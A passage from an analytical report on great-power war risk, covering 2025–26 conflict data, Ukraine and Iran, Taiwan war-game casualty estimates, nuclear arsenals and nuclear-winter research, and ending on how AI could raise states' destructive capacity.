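| 0.2% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If the risk of accidental war is one in 2,000 a year, the new weapons halve the expected harm. At one in 1,000 they hardly change it, and at one in 500 they increase it a lot, even though war has become six times less likely. In reality this risk would probably change too. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to prevent misunderstandings, but faster missiles also gave leaders less time to use it. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these three cases apart.

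## Is the long peace fraying now?

The long peace, in the strict sense of no direct war between great powers, has lasted into December 2026. But war between states has returned after two unusually quiet decades, and in 2025 states fought each other in more separate conflicts than in any year since 1946. Most of the new conflicts were short and small. The exceptions are the war in Ukraine, now one of the deadliest between states since 1945, and the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026.

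### How deadly was 2025?

In June 2026, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program reported 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since 1946. Eight of them had states on both sides, up from two in 2023 and four in 2024. According to Uppsala University's press release, *UCDP*, organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, a total that combines three kinds of killing.

| Kind of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
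|---|---|
| Fighting with a state on at least one side | about 153,000 |
| Deliberate killing of civilians | about 76,500 |
| Fighting between groups that are not states | about 14,500 |

Only the top row includes war between states, and the war in Ukraine accounts for about 62% of it.

The total rose from about 187,000 in 2024, entirely because killings of civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500. That increase came mainly from a paramilitary force massacring civilians after it captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Deaths in fighting that involved states fell slightly from the year before. Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo's yearly overview, that these deaths were also below their 2021 and 2022 levels, but that the last five years brought more of them than the previous twenty.

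In NPR's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians* (2026), Therése Pettersson, one of the Uppsala researchers, called 2025 the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide. PRIO calls it the third deadliest since 1989. Both rankings are right because Pettersson's leaves out 1994, the year of the genocide. The other deadlier year was 2022, when wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine overlapped. Davies, Engström and colleagues counted 310,000 deaths that year in *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (2024).

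The figures for recent years are also likely to change. Uppsala first put the total for 2024 at almost 160,000 and has since raised it by about a sixth. Uppsala and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) both find that 2025 was a very violent year, but they disagree on whether it was worse than 2024. Uppsala reports a rise in deaths, while SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026) reports a fall from 249,000 in 2024 to 238,000 in 2025.

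### The eight conflicts between states

*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett 2026) lists all eight. Except for the Ukraine figure, the death tolls below are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the governments involved made conflicting claims.

| Conflict | Fighting in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Ground and air war all year | about 94,700 |
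| Iran–Israel | Twelve days of air and missile strikes in June | about 1,000 |
| India–Pakistan | Four days of air, drone and missile strikes in May | tens to hundreds |
| Afghanistan–Pakistan | Border battles and air strikes, mostly in October | tens to hundreds |
| Cambodia–Thailand | Border battles in July and December | tens to hundreds |
| Israel–Syria | Israeli air strikes and raids | tens to hundreds |
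| Israel–Yemen | Houthi missiles and Israeli air strikes | tens to hundreds |
| United States and Britain–Yemen | Air strikes on the Houthis, mostly from March to May | hundreds |

Uppsala counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so the war in Ukraine, with nearly 95,000, adds one to the count, the same as a border clash that kills thirty soldiers. Only the war in Ukraine clearly meets the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, though the war between Israel and Iran comes close.

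The eight conflicts are also connected, since the four that involve Israel or Yemen all grew out of the regional crisis that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Uppsala counts two of these four as wars between states only because it treats whoever holds a country's capital as its government, and the Houthi movement holds Yemen's capital. SIPRI groups the conflicts differently and counts six, including one between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo that is not on Uppsala's list. But its count also doubled, from three in 2024, so the increase does not depend on one institute's definitions.

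Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) had already reported more conflicts between states in 2024 than in any year since 1987, so 2025 is not an isolated case. The growing number of states may explain part of a rise since 1946, but it cannot explain a fourfold rise in two years.

### Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in the eastern Donbas region. In February 2022, it launched a full-scale invasion. Ukrainian forces drove the Russian army back from Kyiv that spring and retook the city of Kherson and much of the Kharkiv region in the autumn. Their 2023 offensive failed, and the war became a slow one fought with artillery, drones and small infantry assaults.

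Of the people Uppsala counted as killed in 2025, about 77,700 were on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side. Neither government publishes regular figures, so the researchers compile the totals from open sources. ACLED, another monitoring group, counted nearly 78,000 deaths in all (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The two estimates differ by more than the 14,400 deaths Uppsala recorded in the year's second-deadliest conflict, between Israel and Hamas.

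Uppsala's first estimates for 2022 to 2024 were between 70,000 and just over 80,000 deaths a year, which brings the total by the end of 2025 to more than 300,000. That is well above the death toll that one in eight interstate wars would reach under Clauset's formula. The war is still far less intense than the great-power wars of the last century, since even the Korean War killed more than three times as many soldiers a year.

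The yearly toll has never come close to doubling, but it has not subsided. This pattern fits what Clauset and colleagues found for earlier interstate wars.

By late 2026, the war in Ukraine seemed to be going badly for Russia. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a weekly analysis of the front, found that Russia had lost more ground than it gained for six reporting periods in a row, and thought it 80–95% likely that the autumn offensive in the Donbas had run its course. Toggweiler and Schutter (2026), in *Russlands Blutwalze dreht sich an Ort und Stelle*, reported the highest monthly number of Russian dead so far. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who has an obvious interest in reporting lower Ukrainian losses, said on 6 December that his army's losses had fallen by a quarter in four months (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by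 25% over past 4 months*).

American, European and Ukrainian officials met in early December to agree on a position for peace talks with Russia. CIA director John Ratcliffe doubted that President Putin would bargain seriously yet. Ratcliffe says Putin has in effect promised that Ukraine will fall this winter, and that he may have to consider diplomacy if it does not (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*). If Ratcliffe is right, the two sides still do not know enough about each other's strength to settle after nearly five years of fighting.

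### Iran and South Asia

The twelve-day war of June 2025 did not settle the conflict between Israel and Iran. In February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader but left the regime in power. The Week's *Strategic success or failure?* (2026) describes a four-month regional war. The death toll is still not settled. *The Peace That Never Came* gives 3,334 deaths in the first 31 days, but it is a weak source because it is a personal compilation of conflict data.

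President Trump signed a preliminary agreement with Iran on 17 June. It required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell its oil freely again (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Before the end of the month, someone attacked a commercial ship, American aircraft struck the Iranian coast, and both sides agreed again to stop fighting (D'Urso, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*, 2026). That truce had also broken down by 8 July. The sixty-day ceasefire formally expired on 17 August, but Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026) judged that it had really lasted little more than a week.

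Afghanistan and Pakistan were also still fighting in late 2026. Rahmati (2026), in *Afghanistan-Pakistan Border Erupts in Overnight Heavy Fighting Across Multiple Frontier Areas*, reported exchanges of fire along much of the frontier in September, and local sources described new clashes near the Torkham crossing on 1 November. Two weeks later a British envoy was preparing to visit Pakistan to help the two governments talk, according to *UK envoy to visit Pakistan to facilitate dialogue on issues with Afghanistan* (Ariana News, 2026).

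India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in May 2025. Thailand and Cambodia agreed to a ceasefire in July 2025, fought again in December and signed another ceasefire at the end of that month. These cases, like Iran, suggest that a truce without a settlement is often followed by more fighting. Okamoto and colleagues found a similar pattern for pairs of states with a history of disputes.

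### Does the decline since 1950 still stand?

Spagat and colleagues found fewer wars after 1950 in the Project Mars data, which end in 2011. They also asked in advance how many new wars by 2031 would undo that result. Nearly fifteen of the twenty years from 2011 to 2031 have passed. There is no official list of wars since 2011 under the Mars rules, but a rough one is enough for most of the test.

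Wars since 2011 that would probably count include the civil wars in Syria, Yemen, Libya, South Sudan, Ethiopia and Sudan, the campaign against Islamic State, the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014, the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The full number is probably between twelve and twenty, depending on how one treats sieges, air campaigns and wars fought partly by guerrillas.

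- **Expected:** at the rate of 1800–1950, about 102 wars would have begun in 1951–2026.
- **Actual:** the 49 in Mars plus twelve to twenty more make 61 to 69.
- **Limit:** the decline would remain statistically significant with up to about 85.

So the finding still holds easily for wars of all sizes. The pace of new wars over the last fifteen years is harder to interpret. Twelve would match the rate of 1951–2011, while twenty would match the higher rate before 1950. The comparison with 1900–50 alone was already not statistically significant in 2011, and it would get weaker if the true number is near twenty.

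For the largest quarter of wars, where the test allowed at most three new ones by 2031, it has already failed. A war probably needs between 10,000 and 20,000 soldiers killed in action to belong to that quarter, judging by the median war in Mars and the number above 100,000. Syria, Yemen, Ethiopia and Ukraine very likely all qualify, and Sudan may too. (The fighting in Syria began in 2011, but Mars has no war of this size after 1998.)

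The war in Ukraine has certainly passed 100,000 deaths, and those in Syria and Ethiopia probably have. Together with the four in the Mars dataset, that makes seven wars of this size since 1950, compared with the five expected at the 1800–1950 rate. Chance alone would produce seven or more about a quarter of the time, so the total isn't evidence that wars this large have become more common, but it removes any hint that they have become rarer.

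A similar check on wars between states is less alarming than Uppsala's record count. At Clauset's long-run average rate, between three and four interstate wars should have begun in 2020–26. Three or four did: Azerbaijan and Armenia, Russia and Ukraine, the 2026 war with Iran, and perhaps the twelve-day war before it. After a gap of seventeen years, interstate war has returned to its historical rate of the past two centuries, which gives reason to doubt that the gap was a permanent change.

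### More money for arms

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). It rose for the eleventh year running and was 41% higher than in 2016, after adjusting for inflation.

| Country | Spending in 2025 | Change since 2016 | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | $336 billion | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
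| Russia | $190 billion | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | $114 billion | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Ukraine | $84 billion | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |

Ukraine devotes about as large a share of its economy to war as the United States did in 1944. No great power comes close. Even Russia, in the fourth year of a major war, spent half the share that Britain spent on its forces in 1939.

China's military budget has grown by three-fifths while taking the same share of output. Economic growth accounts for the increase, so the figures are poor evidence that the Chinese government has become more willing to fight. China's neighbours still have to plan for what its forces could do. Taiwan raised its military spending by 14% in 2025, the largest rise since at least 1988, and Japan now spends a larger share of output on its forces than at any time since 1958.

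American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because the government approved no new military aid for Ukraine. The fall will probably be brief. SIPRI's Nan Tian told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that Congress had approved over $1 trillion for 2026 and that the figure could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027. Spending $1.5 trillion would equal nearly 5% of American output in 2025 and, adjusted for inflation, roughly match the country's highest annual military spending during the Second World War.

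### Annexation and strikes on nuclear-armed states

SIPRI thinks the rule against taking territory by force is "under severe strain". The clearest case is Russia, which annexed Crimea in 2014 and in 2022 claimed four more Ukrainian regions, parts of which its army has never held. This counts against the idea that modern states have lost interest in land. It fits the more modest claim that the losses from conquest outweigh the gains, since Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, much of it in ruins, and has had hundreds of thousands of soldiers killed or wounded. But Russia invaded anyway, and the prospect of heavy losses doesn't deter a government that underestimates them.

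The 2025 strikes between India and Pakistan are a different kind of warning. India said it was retaliating for a terrorist attack on tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and The Week (2026) reports that it hit military sites as well as militant camps. During the Kargil fighting of 1999, India had ordered its aircraft not to cross the line that divides Kashmir, but this time both countries hit air bases far from it. The fighting ended quickly, as the theory of nuclear deterrence predicts, but each crisis that ends without disaster may encourage a government to go further in the next.

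Nuclear weapons have also failed to protect their owners from conventional attack. In 2025, Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Neither Israel nor Russia replied with a nuclear strike. The war in Ukraine probably came closest to a nuclear strike in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating. American intelligence estimated about a 50 percent chance that Russia would launch one if Ukrainian forces were about to overrun those troops, but that situation never arose.

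### The case that the peace is ending

The fullest recent warning is "The End of the Longest Peace?", a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral. They sum up the post-war order in three numbers: 80 years without a great-power war, 80 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, and only nine states with nuclear arsenals, although more than 100 could build them. They attribute this partly to luck and partly to deliberate policy, which they think is failing. (RealClearWorld printed the essay's opening, and Vandenbroeck's *Achievements Under Threat* reproduces its argument.)

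Some analysts name five dangers to the long peace. Almost nobody alive remembers a great-power war, China is catching up with the United States, and America's share of the world economy has shrunk. The United States has also worn itself out in long wars of minor importance, and its politics are too divided for a steady foreign policy.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Levy found no sign that states which had just fought a war were more reluctant to fight another, which counts against the plausible idea that war becomes more likely as memories of the last one fade. Allison and Winnefeld's economic figures look misleading. They say the American share of world output fell from a half in 1945 to a quarter at the end of the Cold War and a seventh today, but the seventh apparently adjusts for price differences between countries and the quarter does not. SIPRI's spending figures imply that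 the American share is still just over a quarter at market exchange rates. China's rise is the strongest reason for concern, because a shift in power creates a commitment problem.

Allison also gives an argument against his own view. In an interview, *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration* (Mecklin, 2025), he says that President Trump has damaged the alliances that kept the peace, but that Trump dreads nuclear war, respects Xi Jinping and wants a Nobel Peace Prize. Allison can imagine these attitudes leading to a partnership with China that a more conventional president would not attempt.

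The Yale historian Odd Arne Westad compares the present with the years before 1914 in *The Coming Storm* (2026). In its introduction, published as Macmillan's *Warnings from History*, he describes several great powers competing for influence, growing nationalism, tariffs, and governments that treat every act of a rival as proof of hostility. In the Stimson Center interview *Arne Westad* (2026), he compares the United States to Britain, China to imperial Germany, and Russia to Austria-Hungary, the declining neighbour that drew Germany into war. He worries most that several regional wars could merge in a crisis nobody foresees.

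Some of Westad's comparisons are weaker than others. He writes that the public is more suspicious of rival powers than it was before 1914, and cites polls in which two in five Americans expect war with China within five years. But there are no opinion polls from 1914 to compare these with. He also argues that people once expected battleships and long-range guns to prevent war, as they now expect of nuclear weapons. But none of those older weapons gave a defeated state a secure second strike. He is more convincing when he argues that deterrence is harder to manage among many nuclear powers than between two.

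The debate has also reached China. In a 2025 Global Times essay, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University asks whether the long peace is nearing its end, and partly blames both world wars on a failure to control the forces released by industrialisation. The professor also applies this argument to the Napoleonic Wars, though new weapons explain much less there.

The Uppsala researchers think the record for 2025 supports the view that the American-led order is ending. But Pettersson told Bartlett that the increase began before Trump returned to office, and that researchers cannot use the data to tie it to particular American policies.

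### The case that restraint still holds

A Brookings (2025) paper points out that great-power war has been "generally averted since 1945" and that democracy, despite recent losses, is still far more common than in most of history. Peter Slezkine, who interviewed Westad for the Stimson Center, makes a more specific case. The wars of the past five years have almost all stayed where they began. Neither Russia nor China joined the war in Iran, China did not fight for Pakistan, and the war in Ukraine has hardly spread beyond the two countries, although dozens of governments supply one side or the other. (North Korea did send troops to fight for Russia.)

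American and Russian forces have avoided fighting each other for almost five years, even as American weapons killed Russian soldiers in large numbers, and this is real evidence of restraint. Westad replies that the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 also stayed regional, but the next Balkan crisis, a year later, led to the First World War.

All eight conflicts in 2025 stayed contained, which makes a very high risk per conflict unlikely but barely helps distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk. If each had carried a 20% chance of drawing great powers into war with each other, the chance of all eight staying contained would have been only 17%. At 5% each, it would have been 66%, and at 1% each, 92%.

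The number of conflicts also matters. If each had a 1% chance of starting a world war, two conflicts a year would carry a combined risk of about 2%, and eight would carry nearly 8%. The risk surely differs between conflicts. Fighting between Thailand and Cambodia could hardly start a world war, whereas in Ukraine one great power is fighting on the borders of an alliance that includes three others.

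## How destructive could a great-power war be today?

A great-power war today could kill anywhere from a few dozen people to several billion. At the low end, ships and aircraft would clash for a few weeks before both governments backed down. A conventional war over Taiwan could kill tens of thousands of soldiers within months. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill tens or hundreds of millions directly, and some scientists expect soot from burning cities to cause a famine that kills most of humanity. Other scientists doubt this because they think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

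### A war over Taiwan

The most detailed public estimates for a conventional war come from war games about Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They based the rules on weapons data and past landings such as Normandy, so umpires did not decide each battle by personal judgement.

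In the base scenario, which uses the assumptions judged most likely, Taiwan resists and the United States intervenes quickly. Japan lets American aircraft fight from bases on its soil but stays out unless China attacks it. Chinese missiles destroy most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, and tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers land. But American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles and submarines sink about 90% of the large landing ships, and the troops ashore run out of supplies.

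Over three plays of this scenario, the United States lost an average of 270 combat aircraft and 17 ships, including two aircraft carriers each time. Japan lost 112 aircraft and 26 ships, and China 155 aircraft and 138 ships. About nine in ten of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* reports 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese deaths in a war game. The Chinese figure follows from the game's assumptions, under which a third of the roughly 7,000 casualties ashore are deaths and half of the 15,000 soldiers lost at sea die, for a total of 9,800. Roughly 1,200 Taiwanese soldiers also die, bringing the total to about 14,400, excluding Japanese forces, Taiwanese sailors and airmen, and all civilians. That is almost twice the median for an entire interstate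 war in the Correlates of War data, after only two or three weeks. At that pace, which is similar to the Korean War's, a year of fighting would kill some 250,000 to 375,000 people.

The table adds two scenarios from *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were given the losses in both scenarios as fixed assumptions for studying the consequences for China.

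| Scenario | Length | Human losses |
|---|---|---|
| Partial blockade, then both sides back down | Several weeks | Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese killed |
| CSIS game, base scenario | About two weeks | At least 14,400 killed |
| CSIS games, pessimistic scenarios | About three weeks | 39,000 Chinese and Taiwanese killed or wounded on land, plus losses at sea and in the air |
| Failed invasion | Several months | About 100,000 Chinese soldiers lost, 100,000 Taiwanese casualties (half of them civilians), 6,000 Americans and 1,500 Japanese lost |

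The CSIS losses are a minimum for the whole war, because the games stop after three or four weeks and leave out any fighting in the South China Sea. They may also overstate how well ships can defend themselves. About 6–7% of anti-ship missiles hit their targets in the base scenario, compared with 27% of those fired at alert, defended warships since 1967. But preparation could save many aircraft. In an exercise by Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick that covered the first six days, the United States had spread out its forces and defended its bases better, and most of those forces survived.

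CSIS's *Lights Out?*, based on 26 war games, warned that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that could lead to a large war.

### What would keep such a war small, or make it long?

About 19,000 men in the British army were killed on the first day of the Somme in 1916, more than all the deaths counted in the CSIS base scenario. A war over Taiwan would begin with ships, aircraft and missiles, which are expensive but put fairly few people in danger. An ocean separates China and the United States, and neither could hope to occupy the other. Nuclear deterrence gives both a reason to limit their aims.

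80,000 Hours expects the next great-power war to cause fewer than a million casualties, because few wars of any kind cause more. That seems reasonable as the most likely outcome, but it may understate the expected harm, since a few very large wars account for most war deaths.

Both sides would also run short of their best weapons. In every run of the base scenario, the United States fired all of its roughly 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. In the longer games, China used up its land-based conventional ballistic missiles. These shortages could slow a war without ending it. Most of the pessimistic games ended in stalemate, with Chinese troops holding part of the island and both sides racing to resupply. Cancian and colleagues think the fighting could then last many more months.

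A losing government may also fear that accepting defeat would bring it down. It could keep fighting while its factories replaced the missiles and ships, as Russia has in Ukraine. New allies and attacks on the Chinese mainland would widen the war. In half of the pessimistic war games, American players bombed Chinese air bases. These strikes destroyed hundreds of aircraft in some games, but they also hit the territory of a nuclear power.

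These games excluded nuclear weapons. CSIS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included them in a later series of 15 games, *Confronting Armageddon* (2024). The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and its leaders feared losing power. So a failed invasion, which looks like the best outcome for Taiwan and the United States in the conventional games, could also carry the highest risk of nuclear use.

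### How many nuclear weapons are there?

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), written for SIPRI's yearbook, estimates the arsenals of the nine nuclear-armed states. The table shows the estimated totals for January 2026. Each row is part of the row above it.

| Status | Warheads |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
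| On high alert | 2,100–2,200 |

Russia and the United States own about 83% of the world's stockpiled warheads. Russia has perhaps 4,400 and the United States about 3,700. News reports often give each country more than 5,000 because they include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The world total is still falling because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads, but the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

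China has about 620 warheads, some 20 more than a year earlier, and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The growth therefore adds little to the damage a war using all the world's weapons could do, but much more to the damage China could do after absorbing a first strike.

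No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August, and by December the two governments had not begun negotiations.

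Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no limits and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable. China has little reason to accept a cap while its arsenal is so much smaller. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) suggested there may be an opening, because Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

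Russia and the United States can now deploy more warheads fairly quickly by fitting extra ones to existing missiles. This would increase the most destruction a war could cause, though a few hundred warheads are already enough to wreck either country's main cities. The two governments stopped exchanging official data in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty, so each side has to guess more about the other's forces.

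### What can one warhead do?

The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. The most common warhead on American submarines has a yield of about 90 kilotons, six times as much, and a larger type has about 455. But most of the extra energy goes into hitting nearby buildings harder than necessary. The area that the blast destroys grows more slowly than the yield:

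**area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3)**

A 90-kiloton warhead therefore destroys about 3.3 times the area the Hiroshima bomb did, because 6^(2/3) is 3.3. The 455-kiloton warhead destroys about 9.7 times the area. Five 90-kiloton warheads, with nearly the same total yield, could destroy 16.5 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. This is one reason to put several small warheads on a missile instead of a single large one.

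The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about 12 square kilometres, so a 90-kiloton warhead could destroy about 40, roughly the area that 280 American bombers burned in Tokyo in March 1945. The bombers carried about 1,700 tons of bombs, about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield in tons of TNT, but these were incendiaries and the city was fuel for the fires. One American submarine can carry about 90 nuclear warheads.

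The immediate death toll of a nuclear war would depend mostly on the targets. Researchers at Princeton University simulated an American–Russian war in *Plan A* (2019) and estimated 34 million deaths within hours, not counting later deaths from fallout. A war aimed mainly at missile silos in thinly populated areas would kill fewer people immediately but spread more fallout, because warheads aimed at silos explode near the ground and throw up radioactive soil.

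### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. It would require five steps.

1. **Fires.** Heat from the explosions, broken gas pipes and electrical faults set cities alight. Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not.
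2. **Soot.** Burning wood, plastics and oil produce black soot. Rain washes it out within days or weeks if it stays low. If it reaches the stratosphere, more than about ten kilometres up, there is no rain to remove it. Sunlight also warms the soot and the air around it, which makes them rise further.
3. **Cooling.** The soot spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. It can remain there for years.
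4. **Crop loss.** Colder summers, earlier frosts, less light and less rain reduce harvests, including in countries that took no part in the war.
5. **Famine.** Food stocks run out. Governments may ban exports to feed their own people, which leaves importing countries with the largest shortages.

Xia and colleagues calculated the last two steps in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food two years after wars of different sizes.

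| War | Warheads | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's production of food calories falls by about 90% within three or four years. Famine kills far more people than the explosions in every case, and most of the victims live outside the countries at war.

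The totals assume that international food trade stops and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, both of which make the famine worse. They also assume that survivors share the remaining food so that as many people as possible get just enough to live on. That lowers the totals, but real governments would hardly manage it. The American–Russian case uses more warheads than all nine nuclear states combined now have deployed, so both sides would have to bring many out of storage.

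The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Xia and colleagues took their amounts from earlier estimates. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires and smoke plumes directly in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They studied the same small war, with 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, compared with the 5 million in the table. They concluded that lasting global cooling was very unlikely.

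Alan Robock, who co-wrote the famine study, and two colleagues objected that Reisner's team had modelled the fires on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. They also thought the 40-minute simulation ended too soon to show how high the smoke would rise. Reisner's team replied with runs that included more fuel and still found little soot at high altitude. But Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, found that although smoke stayed low and rain removed it when there was little fuel in each square metre, with much more fuel it reached the stratosphere and stayed for about four years.

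Past fires offer some evidence for each side. Smoke from the burning oil wells of Kuwait in 1991 stayed low, although some scientists had predicted that it would rise and cool much of Asia. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. So sunlight can lift soot as the theory predicts, but not every large fire sends soot high enough for this to happen.

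In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies review all the steps but do not settle on a single estimate of the cooling or the deaths. They take the possibility of severe effects on climate and food seriously but find large gaps in what scientists know, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. They recommend that research groups run the same scenarios through several models and compare the results.

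Reisner's result is much less reassuring for a war between the United States and Russia. If only a twenty-fifth of the expected 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere in that war too, the total would be 6 million tonnes, slightly more than in the smallest case in the table, where about 255 million people have no food. The fraction could well be higher, because bigger warheads start bigger fires, or lower, if many of the targets were missile silos surrounded by farmland. A famine that kills hundreds of millions of people therefore seems possible even with fairly low soot estimates, but the projection of five billion deaths depends on high estimates at several steps.

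### Biological weapons

A contagious disease used as a weapon could spread far beyond the battlefield because infected people carry it with them, often before they feel ill. If each patient infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Some biological weapons don't spread this way, such as anthrax, which kills people who inhale its spores but hardly ever passes from one person to another.

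States have seldom used biological weapons, partly because they work slowly and are hard to control. Japan spread plague, cholera and other diseases in China during the Second World War. In one campaign in 1942, it reportedly infected more than 10,000 of its own soldiers, about 1,700 of whom died. Nuclear weapons also deter enemies more reliably, because their effects are immediate and easy to demonstrate.

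Most states have joined a 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check whether they comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. 80,000 Hours expects progress in biotechnology to make these weapons cheaper, which could tempt states that cannot afford nuclear ones. In a great-power war, accidents in hurried weapons programmes may pose as much danger as deliberate attacks.

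### Are rich societies more fragile or more resilient?

Rich societies depend on systems that a war could break quickly. Water pumps, fuel stations, hospitals and payment systems soon fail without electricity, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. In the CSIS base scenario, Taiwan survives as a self-governing state but has no electricity or basic services. The damage would also spread through trade, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war there would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. RAND has advised the American government to prepare for losing critical supplies from China.

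But rich countries have more engineers, spare equipment and savings, and much of their consumption is not essential. They can close shopping centres to keep hospitals running. Ukraine is much poorer, and by mid-2024 it had lost about two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation, according to the International Energy Agency. Its government and army still kept working, partly because neighbours sent electricity and spare parts.

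Japanese cities and the West German economy recovered quickly after 1945 despite heavy damage. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) found that the typical bombed Japanese city regained its former size relative to other cities within about fifteen years, though Hiroshima took about thirty. West Germany produced more in the early 1950s than the same area had before the war. Bombing had destroyed many homes but a smaller share of machinery, and most skilled workers had survived.

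These countries also had outside help, because the American economy had come through the war undamaged and could send food, fuel, loans and machines. Much of the world could probably provide similar help after a conventional war over Taiwan. But after a full nuclear exchange, North America, Europe and Russia might all need help at once, and nuclear winter would leave the remaining countries with little food to spare.

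Rich countries would have some protection even then, because they feed a large share of their grain to animals and people could eat that grain instead. Poor countries that import food have no such reserve, and many people there already spend much of their income on food. These countries could face the worst famine even if they took no part in the war.

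## How could AI change the scale and likelihood of great-power war?

AI could make a great-power war larger by cutting the cost of weapons and of the factories that build them. It could make one more likely by speeding up decisions, exposing hidden nuclear forces, or convincing a government that its rival is about to pull far ahead. The evidence is strongest for cheaper weapons, because drones have already changed the war in Ukraine. The case for the other three effects rests on simulations, engineering estimates and arguments about how leaders might reason.

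### More firepower for the same money

AI could raise all three factors in a state's destructive capacity: its output, the share of output it can devote to war, and the destruction each dollar buys. If output grew by 10% a year instead of 3%, while damage per dollar still grew by 2%, capacity would double every six years instead of every fourteen, though no leading economy has ever sustained 10% growth for long. Automation could also increase the share of output available for war by freeing workers from farms and factories, whose need for labour limited mobilisation in both world wars.

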